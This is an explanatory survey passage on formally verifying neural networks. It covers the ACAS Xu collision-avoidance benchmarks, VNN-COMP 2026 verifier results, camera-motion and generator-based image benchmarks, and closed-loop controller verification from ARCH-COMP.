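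A 2-norm radius of 0.5 covers a change of half the brightness range in any one colour value. If all 150,528 values change equally, the same radius covers a change of only about 0.0013 in each, or a third of one brightness step. Smoothing therefore protects well against changes concentrated in a few values but gives a weak guarantee in the infinity norm, which most of the competition's image benchmarks use.

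The guarantee is also statistical. At 99.9% confidence, each image has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being given too large a radius because of an unlucky sample. More copies reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. With σ = 0.5, 10,000 unanimous votes can support a radius of at most about 1.60, and 100,000 raise that limit only to 1.91. Adding more noise gives a larger radius for the same vote share but makes the image harder to recognise.

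Finally, the radius applies to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may still change its answer after a much smaller disturbance. Getting the guarantee in operation therefore requires using the vote, which means running the network many times per image. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a statistical option in NNV that keeps the original network. It uses conformal prediction, which samples disturbances to estimate a range that should contain the output for most new ones. This scales better than NNV's exact methods, but the probability applies to disturbances drawn at random, not to those an attacker chooses.

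## Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the basis of one of the most studied benchmarks in the field. The system tracks another aircraft, called the intruder, and advises its own aircraft whether to turn. The original design looks up this advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for older avionics, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. The benchmark uses an early prototype of these networks, which have only five inputs.

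Each network receives the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas an image classifier chooses the class with the highest. The advice also depends on the previous advisory and on the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine time values from 0 to 100 seconds. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total.

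### Ten properties

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties that these networks should have. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which are no substitute for a proof. Three of the properties are:

- **Property 1:** The intruder is at least 55,948 feet (17 km) away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 or more. The score for "clear of conflict" must then be at most 1,500.
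- **Property 3:** The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and approaching at 960 feet per second or more, while the aircraft itself flies at 980 or more. "Clear of conflict" must not win.
- **Property 7:** The aircraft will keep their vertical separation for another 100 seconds. A strong turn must never win, whatever the distance, angles and speeds.

These are modest requirements. Property 1 only requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold, which doesn't guarantee that the network will choose that advice. In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. A proof of property 3 rules out a glaring error but is weak evidence that the network's advice prevents collisions.

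The regions also differ greatly in size. Property 7 covers all angles, distances up to 60,760 feet and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. Property 1 covers about one part in 5,000 of that space, and property 3 about one part in 40 million.

### Robustness at five points

Katz and colleagues also tested robustness at five arbitrary inputs to one network. They asked whether the advisory could change within a distance δ in the infinity norm, for five values of δ. At points 2, 3 and 5, they proved that it could not, even at 0.1, the largest value. Points 1 and 4 have pointwise radii between 0.025 and 0.05. The times for three of the points were:

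| δ | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | proof, 57 s | proof, 1 s | proof, 6 s |
| 0.025 | proof, 609 s | proof, 53 s | proof, 221 s |
| 0.05 | counterexample, 24 s | proof, 99 s | proof, 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | counterexample, 239 s | proof, 436 s | proof, 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | counterexample, 135 s | proof, 863 s | proof, 14,560 s |

A tenfold increase in δ made the proof for point 5 take about 2,400 times as long. For point 1, the slowest check was the proof whose δ was closest to the radius.

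Katz and colleagues don't give the units of δ. In the units used for the ten properties, a δ of 0.1 would mean about an inch of distance but almost 6 degrees of angle. That combination would be odd, so they more likely rescaled the inputs to similar ranges first. If each range had length 1, a δ of 0.1 would allow errors of about 6,000 feet and 36 degrees, and the proofs for points 2, 3 and 5 would be much stronger than they look.

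A robustness proof shows that the network gives the same advisory near an input as at that input, so it can succeed even if the advisory is wrong. Each of the ten properties instead specifies which advisories are acceptable throughout a region, and writing one requires knowledge of flying. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) took an intermediate approach, using Reluplex to check regions in which the advisory should stay the same. It reported proofs for 177 regions, ruling out every other advisory in 125 of them and particular advisories in the remaining 52.

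### From days to seconds

Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, extends the simplex method for linear programs. It lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, then adjusts their values to repair the mismatch. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

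On eight simpler questions about two of the networks, Reluplex needed at most 93 seconds each. Gurobi, a commercial MIP solver, settled three of them within four hours, and none of four general-purpose logic solvers settled more than two. The ten properties were much harder:

| Property | Networks | Proofs | Counterexamples | Timeouts | Total time, without timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 4.6 days |
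| 2 | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 hours |
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | 1 each | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 days |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 hours |

Later verifiers were much faster than Reluplex. *NNV* (2020) lists verification times for property 4 on the network used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and one second remains before vertical separation is lost. Reluplex took 1,267 seconds, while ReluVal, which splits the input region instead of the ReLUs, took 1.13 seconds.

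The 2026 competition checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 questions with a time limit of 116 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck settled all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The first 45 questions in their results appear to be property 1. PyRAT proved each of them in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, about 73 seconds in total, whereas Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours per network and failed on four. Newer hardware explains part of the difference, but probably not most of it.

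SuperSimple, the deliberately basic entry, settled 92 questions, or 49.5%. Its proofs rely on linear bound propagation without any splitting. Its developer, Konstantin Kaulen, entered it partly to find benchmarks that have become too easy to be useful. A set of malware classifiers looks like one, since SuperSimple settled 99.3% of it. ACAS Xu still distinguishes SuperSimple from the leading tools, but no longer distinguishes the leading tools from each other. (A tool called ReluSplitter has since rewritten some of the networks to make them harder to verify.)

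### Why splitting the inputs works

SuperSimple proved none of the first 45 questions. Property 1 covers every angle and heading, and over such a wide region many ReLUs can be either on or off, which loosens the computed bounds. A verifier can tighten them by splitting the region into smaller boxes and bounding each one.

For example, suppose the verifier must prove that h₁ − h₂ − x + 0.3 is positive, where h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), and x is between −1 and 1. The value is always 0.3, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1.7. If the verifier splits the input range at x = 0, one ReLU is always on and the other always off in each half, so the expression simplifies to 0.3. This takes two cases, while splitting the ReLUs one at a time could create four.

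In a real network, a cut rarely lines up neatly with the points where ReLUs switch, so the verifier keeps halving the boxes it can't yet settle and discards the rest. Whether this is practical depends on the number of inputs. Halving every side of a five-dimensional box once produces 32 boxes, and doing so three times produces 32,768, which a GPU can process in batches. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, halving every side just once would produce about 10²³⁶ boxes.

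The 2026 results contain a rough test of how much splitting contributes. Agate, an unfinished verifier, combines input splitting with plain interval arithmetic, which usually gives much looser bounds than SuperSimple's linear propagation. Agate nevertheless proved 85 of the ACAS Xu questions, while SuperSimple proved 54. (Agate came last because a bug spoiled its counterexamples.)

The leading tools combine splitting with better bounds. According to Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks, while CORA can split both at once. In 2025, α,β-CROWN gained a method that cuts away the part of a box already proved safe by its bounds, which leaves less to split.

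### Comparing two networks or two inputs

The 2026 competition also had two new ACAS Xu sets, called isomorphic and monotonic. Each has 50 questions with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Both use only the new multi-network property format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt, 2026) gives this format a precise syntax and meaning, which the old one lacked.

Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of the two sets, so the exact properties are unclear. "Isomorphic" suggests that two networks must behave alike on every input in a region. An engineer would want proof of this before replacing a network with a smaller or retrained version. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) had already addressed this kind of question for four such versions of ACAS Xu networks, two retrained and two smaller. "Monotonic" suggests that a change in one input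 must always move a score in the same direction. For instance, the score for "clear of conflict" might have to improve, or at least not worsen, as the intruder gets further away.

| Tool | Isomorphic: proofs | Isomorphic: counterexamples | Monotonic: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 47 |
| NNV | – | – | 50 |

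Two networks of the original size have 600 ReLUs between them, but if both receive the same input, they have only five input values between them. Input splitting should therefore still work, which may be why α,β-CROWN settled the whole isomorphic set. But the set is harder than the original benchmark for the other tools. PyRAT left ten questions unresolved and Vibecheck left twelve.

All 50 monotonic questions have counterexamples, so the set tests a tool's ability to find counterexamples but not its ability to prove properties. The result isn't necessarily alarming, because a network that imitates a table will probably have small bumps in its scores, and one bump anywhere in the region is enough to produce a counterexample. The totals don't show how large the bumps are or whether any changes the advice.

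In 2017, Katz and colleagues tried to prove what they called global robustness, meaning that any two close inputs produce close scores. They compared two copies of a network, as in the two-copy program for Φ_m, and succeeded only on small networks. This problem appears harder than the isomorphic set because both inputs vary and the region is the whole input space.

### What happens after the advice

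The ACAS Xu benchmark is called "solved" because every question in it has an answer, but a quarter of those answers are counterexamples. Many of the counterexamples aren't faults. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 networks but later judged them acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. The violation of property 8 was more serious because it involved an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

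The competition also checks properties 3 and 4 on three networks that Katz and colleagues left out. Both properties forbid "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. These three networks, however, handle situations where the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute, so "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice.

Even if every property held, the proofs would cover only one advisory at a time. Once the aircraft turns, the distance and angles change, the system may switch to another of the 45 networks, and the next advisory may differ. If the system alternated between left and right turns, each advisory could be defensible and the aircraft could still fly into the intruder. Ruling this out requires closed-loop verification, which covers the networks and the aircraft's motion together.

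The closed-loop results are less reassuring than the competition scores. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified two open-source systems, but both are simplified examples inspired by early versions of ACAS. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that nobody had proved that the 45 prototype networks would prevent collisions from every starting position.

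In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) concluded that the compressed system is unsafe. They analysed an approximation that rounds the aircraft's state to a grid, and they favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight. Dropping these assumptions would add ways to collide without removing any. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) have since proposed the closed-loop problem as a separate benchmark in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*.

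## Camera movement and image-based steering

Input splitting works for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but fails when every pixel is a separate input. However, pixels rarely change independently. If a robot's camera shifts by a centimetre, thousands of pixels may change, but one number describes the shift. Several benchmarks therefore define the disturbance by a few variables. Some are physical, such as the camera's position, and others are learned and turned into an image by a generative network.

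Ladner and colleagues list these 2026 results for α,β-CROWN:

| Set | What can vary | Variables | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRoom | camera shift or turn | 1 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| LinearizeNN | an aircraft's position and heading, two learned variables | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Distribution shift | learned description of a sheared digit | probably 8 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| cGAN | distance to a vehicle, four learned variables | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

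### MetaRoom: from a camera path to pixel ranges

MetaRoom contains views of indoor objects, rendered from a dense 3D point cloud of a whole room. The networks sort the objects into 20 classes. In the competition, the camera may either move along its line of sight or turn about one axis, by amounts such as 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees.

The shift is only a hundredth of a millimetre. If the camera's view is 60 degrees wide, each of the image's 56 columns covers about one degree, so the turn moves the picture by only roughly 1/4,000 of a pixel.

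The competition's file format cannot describe a camera path, so the proposers convert it beforehand. They project the point cloud from the camera positions within the radius and record the lowest and highest value of each pixel in each colour. The verifier receives these 5,376 ranges (32 by 56 pixels in three colours) and lets every value vary independently within its range.

Converting camera movement into a separate brightness range for each pixel discards the link between pixels. Suppose an edge moves across two neighbouring pixels as the camera shifts, so that one has brightness t and the other 1 − t, with t between 0 and 1. Their sum is always 1, but the separate ranges also allow both pixels to be black or both white, so the sum could be anything from 0 to 2. If the correct class leads by the sum minus 0.5, the lead is 0.5 at every camera position, but the lower bound computed from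 the ranges is −0.5, so the verifier cannot complete the proof.

If the ranges are right, a proof for them still covers every real view on the path. But a counterexample may be an image that no camera position produces, so the six counterexamples don't show that a camera movement within the radius can cause a wrong output. Rendering more views along the path to look for such a movement would take little compute.

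α,β-CROWN, Bright and Vibecheck each proved 93 properties and found six counterexamples, while CORA proved 90 properties. The three leading tools therefore settle nearly every property in the set at these radii, but a larger radius would widen the pixel ranges and include many more images that no camera movement could produce.

Splitting the camera path into pieces and proving each one separately would help. A path of 0.1 metres in each direction divides into 10,000 pieces of the size used in the competition, so at ten seconds per proof, one image would take a little over a day. This is feasible only because a single variable changes. The code repository *camera motion smoothing* lists six camera motions in the full dataset, and splitting all six this finely at once would give 10²⁴ pieces.

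### Larger movements by smoothing

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), who created the dataset, had already certified much larger movements in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*. They report a certified accuracy of 81.7% for shifts of up to 0.1 metres in either direction along the line of sight, a radius 10,000 times that of the competition's example. They also tested the method on a robot arm carrying a camera.

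One form of randomised smoothing adds noise to the camera's position instead of the pixels. The pixels in each noisy view therefore stay consistent with each other, and the certified radius is measured in metres.

The 81.7% can't be compared directly with the competition's 93 proofs, because it is a statistical result for a smoothed classifier, while the proofs are deterministic and apply to ordinary networks. Smoothing also needs a large number of projected views. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024) reduces that number by moving the noise from the 3D camera position to the 2D image.

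Hu, Liu and Zhao (2023), in *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, argue that a probabilistic guarantee isn't enough where safety is critical, because some certificates will be false. They propose deterministic verification over the camera's movement itself, and the competition's benchmark set is a simplified version of their work. So far, the competition's deterministic results cover movements too small to matter to a robot, and the results at a useful scale are statistical.

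### Steering from a generated runway

A moving camera in a mapped room has an exact geometric model. A camera on an aircraft's wing has none, because tyre marks, light and the painted dashes on the runway also affect the image. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the missing model with a learned one. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of *Reluplex*.)

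The controller steers a Cessna that taxies at 5 metres per second. It takes an 8-by-16 greyscale image and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A fixed formula then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. For example, an aircraft 5 metres to one side and pointing straight ahead steers 3.7 degrees back towards the centre.

The image has only 128 values, but nobody can write down which combinations of them look like a runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 images from the X-Plane flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. In a GAN, one network generates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from the training images. The generator here takes p, θ and two latent variables, extra inputs with no preset meaning that account for the remaining variation, such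 as whether a dash is in view.

The first generator was a convolutional network that their verifier could not handle, so they trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 units to imitate it. They connected its output to the controller's input. The joined network takes four numbers and returns a state estimate, so the image becomes an internal layer and input splitting works again. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the substitute generator and the small grey images among the simplifications that made the problem tractable. The original camera images were 200 by 360 pixels in colour, or 216,000 values.

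The proof covers the aircraft's whole path, not just one decision. Katz, Corso and colleagues divided positions from −11 to 11 metres and headings from −30 to 30 degrees into a 128-by-128 grid. For each cell, they computed the lowest and highest steering angle over every state in the cell and every allowed value of the latent variables. They then used equations of motion to find all the cells the aircraft could reach one time step later. The latent variables can take new values at every step, so the result also holds when the runway's appearance keeps changing.

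They proved two properties:

- **Staying on the runway:** The runway extends 10 metres to each side of the centre line. From any position on it, the aircraft stays on the runway if its initial heading error is reasonably small. The result is inconclusive for cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards.
- **Reaching the centre:** If the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

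Reaching the centre in time, the second property, doesn't imply staying on the runway, the first. Even with perfect estimates, an aircraft that starts 9.9 metres from the centre and points 10 degrees outwards drifts about 0.4 metres further and briefly leaves the runway before it turns back and reaches the centre in time.

### The LinearizeNN benchmark

Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak built LinearizeNN from the same joined network. They approximate the network with linear formulas. Each formula covers one region of the four inputs and has an error margin. The benchmark tests whether the network's output stays within that margin of the formula throughout the region. If it does, an engineer can analyse the aircraft's motion with the formulas, which are much easier to handle than the network.

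The old property format could not compare an output with a formula that depends on the input, so the proposers added a connection that copies the four inputs to the output. They also added a linear layer that evaluates the formula.

Nine tools settled all 60 properties, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. SuperSimple found the counterexample but proved only 14 properties. As with ACAS Xu, the small number of inputs helps only tools that split. The counterexample shows that one error margin is too narrow, but it doesn't show that the aircraft leaves the runway. The 59 proofs also don't establish anything about safety until someone uses the formulas in an analysis of the aircraft's path.

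### Sheared digits

The distribution-shift benchmark uses a generator to shear MNIST digits, slanting them as in italic type. It comes from the developers of the verifier Marabou and follows a 2022 paper by Haoze Wu and colleagues on certifying robustness to real-world shifts. The generator takes a digit and a short list of latent variables, and a classifier then labels the sheared image. The property holds if the classifier correctly labels every image the generator produces from latent variables within a ball. Another network sets the centre of that ball by predicting the average shear for the digit.

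Ladner and colleagues give the joined network 792 inputs, eight more than the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The original digit is fixed in each question, so presumably only the eight extra inputs vary. Six tools settled all 72 questions, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples, and SuperSimple settled 61.

Slanting a digit turns some pixels from black to white, so the disturbance can be large in pixel terms. An infinity-norm region that included the slanted image would have to let those pixels vary over almost their full range, so it would also contain images that look nothing like the digit. The pointwise radii in the digits section therefore give little information about resistance to shear.

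A resilience bound needs a unit, but the radius of a ball of latent variables has no obvious one. An engineer can't convert it into degrees of slant without testing the generator. Shear doesn't require a learned generator, because the transformation has an exact formula. This makes it a useful test case, since anyone can compute the true sheared images and check whether the generator comes close to them. Changes such as weather have no such formula.

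### Images the generator cannot produce

Katz, Corso and colleagues state that their guarantees for the taxiing controller hold only for images the generator can produce, so the proof doesn't apply to real runway images outside that set. Their training images came from one short stretch of runway, and they leave other weather and times of day to future work.

They measure how much the generator misses using recall, the share of training images that have a generated image within a chosen distance. For each training image, they keep the position and heading fixed and search the latent variables for the closest generated image in the 2-norm. Recall exposed a failure in another version of the generator, trained directly as a GAN, which produced only views between the painted dashes. A generator with less variety gives the verifier fewer images to cover, so a proof based on that version would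 have been easier to obtain but less useful.

Even with high recall, real images can differ from the generated ones, and the controller could react differently to two images a distance of 1 apart. Changing one pixel from black to white gives that distance, as does changing all 128 pixels by 0.088 each, or about 22 brightness steps out of 255. Allowing some pixel noise around every generated image would cover any real image within the noise limit. Katz, Corso and colleagues suggest this combination as future work, but it would add 128 inputs to the existing four and undo much of the simplification.

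Generators can also produce images that no camera would record. Katz, Corso and colleagues noticed flawed images at the extremes of the latent variables and narrowed each range from ±1 to ±0.8. They report that this barely affected recall, but it removed 36% of the latent space, and they made the change after seeing their first verification results.

Another reply is to compare the controller's reactions to real and generated images, since pixel differences matter only if they change the steering. Katz, Corso and colleagues found similar estimation errors on both, and similar paths from nine starting positions. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) makes this comparison on images held out from training, a fairer test than recall on the training set. It covers taxiing and emergency braking, and describes braking as still an open problem. It also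 mentions a 2025 method that checks every image from a colour generator with attention layers, so generators can now be more complex than the one from 2021.

The cGAN benchmark tests image generators directly. Each generator produces an image of the road ahead with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The property holds if the estimate stays close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 12 of the 21 instances. Either network could be at fault in each case. If the generator is at fault, a braking proof that relied on it would assign the wrong distance to some images.

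Pixel norms have the same limitation, because a proof for small changes to each pixel doesn't cover a new tyre mark or a shadow. Their advantage is that anyone can check whether an image lies in the region by subtracting it from the original, whereas the same check with a generator requires a search over the latent variables. The generated set is still more relevant to keeping an aircraft on a runway, but the proof's value depends on the strength of the evidence that real images fall inside or very near that set.

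## Robot controllers verified together with the machine they steer

The bounds for the agent and highway games cover one decision at a time. But each decision moves the machine, and the next reading depends on its new position, so an error that is harmless once can cause trouble when it recurs.

Suppose a machine has to stay within 1 metre of a line. Without correction, its distance x from the line grows by 20% per time step. The controller moves it back by 0.7 times the measured distance. With a sensor error e, the next distance is 1.2x − 0.7(x + e), which is 0.5x − 0.7e. If the machine is on the line and the reading is off by 1 metre, it moves 0.7 metres away, which is within the limit. If the same error occurs at the next step, the machine ends up 1.05 metres away, and further repeats push it towards 1.4 metres. The largest error it can tolerate at every step is about 0.71 metres, half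 of what a check of the first step alone would allow.

To cover such effects, closed-loop verification describes the machine by its state, a list of numbers such as position and speed. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the machine can be in after starting from a permitted state. A set of states is forward invariant if a machine that starts inside it never leaves. In the example, the strip within 1 metre of the line is forward invariant for sensor errors up to 0.71 metres.

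The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the machine settles at its target. With exact readings, the example machine returns to the line from any distance. But if its motor can correct by at most 0.5 metres per step, it returns only from less than 2.5 metres away. At 2.5 metres the machine also drifts by 0.5 metres per step, so the motor can only hold it in place.

### One control step

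*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) defines the one-step reachable set as all the states that can follow from the current set of states under the controller and the machine's equations. Verifiers usually enclose this set in a simpler shape, such as a box with one range per state variable. If the box contains no unsafe state, neither does the reachable set.

A small system from *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) can serve as an example. It has two state variables and a controller with one output, u:

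- next x₁ = 0.2x₁ − u
- next x₂ = 0.1x₁ + 0.3x₂

The controller is a network with three hidden units that approximates the formula u = −x₁ + 2x₂. Suppose x₁ starts between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose also that bound propagation shows the network stays within 0.05 of the formula throughout this box. The next x₁ is then 1.2x₁ − 2x₂, give or take 0.05, so it lies between −0.17 and 0.57, and the next x₂ lies between 0.21 and 0.29. These two ranges form the starting box for the following step.

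Repeating this can give useless results even for a good controller. If the network matched the formula exactly, the system would be stable, and deviations would eventually shrink by about 20% per step. After ten steps, the exact range of x₁ is 0.40 wide, but a verifier that draws a new box at every step gets a range 12.6 wide, and its boxes keep growing by about 38% per step.

The excess comes from combinations of x₁ and x₂ that cannot occur. After the first step, x₁ can be at its maximum of 0.52 only if x₂ is 0.23, but the box also pairs 0.52 with 0.21. The verifier includes these impossible states when it computes the next step, so the error compounds.

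A verifier can reduce the excess by bounding several steps at once, though this takes more computation. It can also divide the starting set into smaller boxes or use shapes that record how the variables depend on each other. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a curved generalisation of the zonotopes in the digits section. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models, polynomials with a guaranteed error margin.

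### Three benchmarks from ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify systems with continuous motion. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round for neural-network controllers, which had 12 benchmarks and four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. In most benchmarks, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant in between. The machine moves according to differential equations, so the verifier must also enclose its motion between readings.

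These are three of the benchmarks:

| | Car following | Robot navigation | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Controller | 5 layers of 20 units | 2 hidden layers of 64 | 3 hidden layers of 64 |
| Initial set | gap of 79 to 100, own speed 30 to 30.2 | both coordinates 2.9 to 3.1, at rest | position and velocity within ±0.4 in each direction |
| Duration | 5 s | 6 s | 5 s |
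| Readings | every 0.1 s | every 0.2 s | every 0.1 s |

In the car benchmark, the car ahead brakes suddenly, and the controlled car must keep a safe distance of 10 plus 1.4 times its own speed, which is 52 at a speed of 30. The robot must avoid a square obstacle and be in its goal region after six seconds. The quadrotor must reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there.

The navigation benchmark has two controllers. One comes from standard reinforcement learning, and the other from a reinforcement-learning version of the set-based training used for CORA's digit networks. The table gives the time each tool took to complete its proof:

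| Tool | Car following | Navigation, standard | Navigation, set-based | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 3.2 s | 412 s | 2.3 s | 33 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.9 s | 135 s | 22 s | 3,466 s |
| immrax | 0.1 s | – | 33 s | – |
| JuliaReach | 0.5 s | no proof | 7.6 s | no proof |

Car following was easy for every tool, but performance differed much more on the quadrotor. CROWN-Reach divided its initial set into 1,024 parts and still took almost an hour, about 100 times as long as CORA. JuliaReach's enclosures were too loose for a proof, although simulations suggest that the controller works.

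The training method greatly affected verification times on the navigation benchmark. CORA verified the set-based controller about 180 times as fast as the standard one, and CROWN-Reach verified it six times as fast. CROWN-Reach needed 640 parts for the standard controller and 25 for the set-based one. CORA's developers also helped to develop set-based training, so CORA might suit it especially well, but the results from CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach also favor the set-based controller.

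A simulation only approximates the machine's motion in continuous time, so a simulated run that violates the property may not reflect a real violation. When CORA finds such a run, it encloses the run in a reachable set to confirm the violation. JuliaReach does something similar. Both tools refuted the airplane benchmark this way, and CROWN-Reach refuted it by simulation.

### Little change since 2025

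*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which used the same 12 benchmarks and also included the tool NNV. Sasaki and colleagues find that the four returning tools settled essentially the same questions in 2026, on the same hardware. The main change was speed. JuliaReach's time for one double-pendulum controller fell from 40 minutes to 14, and its time for a cart on a spring from 232 seconds to 66. JuliaReach's developers rewrote its libraries partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code, so some of this gain may only restore lost speed.

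The tools don't all analyse the same system. immrax models the controller as reacting continuously rather than at fixed intervals, which changes the result for a single pendulum whose angle must be between 0 and 1 from half a second onwards. The other three tools proved this property for a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds, but under immrax's assumption the same controller brings the pendulum into the permitted range too late. A closed-loop proof therefore applies only to the stated update rate. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report a second disagreement of this kind, on attitude control, but in the 2026 account the results table marks immrax's result as a refutation while the text describes it as a proof.

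### Safety certificates in one network

All these reachability proofs end at a fixed time. A safety certificate can remove the time limit by reducing the question to a single step. The certificate is a function that gives each state a number, and the states with a number of at most zero, say, form the claimed safe set. The verifier has to prove two things:

- Every state in the set meets the safety requirement.
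- From every state in the set, the next state is also in the set, which makes it forward invariant.

Together, these guarantee that a machine starting in the set stays safe indefinitely. For the machine in the opening example, |x| − 1 is a valid certificate if the readings are exact, because it is at most zero within 1 metre of the line and each step halves the distance.

The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP covers certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. It combines the certificate, the controller and the machine's equations into one network, so ordinary network verifiers can check both of the certificate's conditions. The benchmark is difficult because the input region is the whole bounded state space, whereas most benchmarks use a small region around one input.

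LSNC-ReLU, another VNN-COMP set, concerns stability. It uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and meant to decrease at every step. If the verifier proves that V decreases from every state where V is below some level c, and the machine can't leave that set of states, they all belong to the region of attraction. In the example with the limited motor, V = |x| decreases at every distance below 2.5 metres, so c can be as high as 2.5.

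The machine in LSNC-ReLU is a planar quadrotor with six state variables. A small ReLU network approximates its physical equations, which removes the sines and cosines. The whole problem has only 275 parameters. Each of the 80 questions covers a randomly chosen ring of states where V lies between two levels.

Ladner and colleagues list these results for the two sets in 2026 (a dash means they list none):

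| Tool | Cersyve: proofs | Cersyve: counterexamples | LSNC-ReLU: proofs | LSNC-ReLU: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 68 | 12 |
| Vibecheck | 6 | 6 | 68 | 12 |
| NeuralSAT | 6 | 6 | – | – |
| PyRAT | 5 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| CORA | 5 | 6 | – | – |
| NNV | 1 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 6 | – | – |

Three tools settled all 12 cersyve questions. SuperSimple found every counterexample but, without splitting, completed no proof. A counterexample shows only that the certificate is wrong. The machine may still be safe, since another certificate might work for the same controller. According to Ladner and colleagues, each task has one pre-trained certificate and one fine-tuned one. The equal numbers of proofs and counterexamples would be consistent with fine-tuning having repaired the certificates, but the totals alone can't confirm this.

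On LSNC-ReLU, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything, even though the network is tiny. Their 68 proofs don't by themselves establish a stable region, because the random rings may leave gaps and some of the 12 counterexamples may lie inside the region an engineer would want to use. The proofs also concern the approximate equations, so they apply to the real quadrotor only if V decreases by more than the approximation error could add.

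### Counterparts of the resilience bound

For a controller and its machine, the closest equivalents of a robustness bound are the size of the set of initial states, the size of the stable region, and the amount of sensor noise the system tolerates.

The initial set is the easiest of these to measure, because a proof for one set also covers every set inside it. But as with a pointwise radius, a proof may fail because of a limit of the tool rather than a fault in the controller. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only for starting values within ±0.004, while CORA verified it for ±0.4, a range 100 times as wide in each of six variables.

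CORA verified CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, only for a smaller set of initial states. This set covered 40% of the original range in each of the four variables, or about 2.6% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps make this benchmark hard. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, which gives 500 steps, compared with 50 for the quadrotor.

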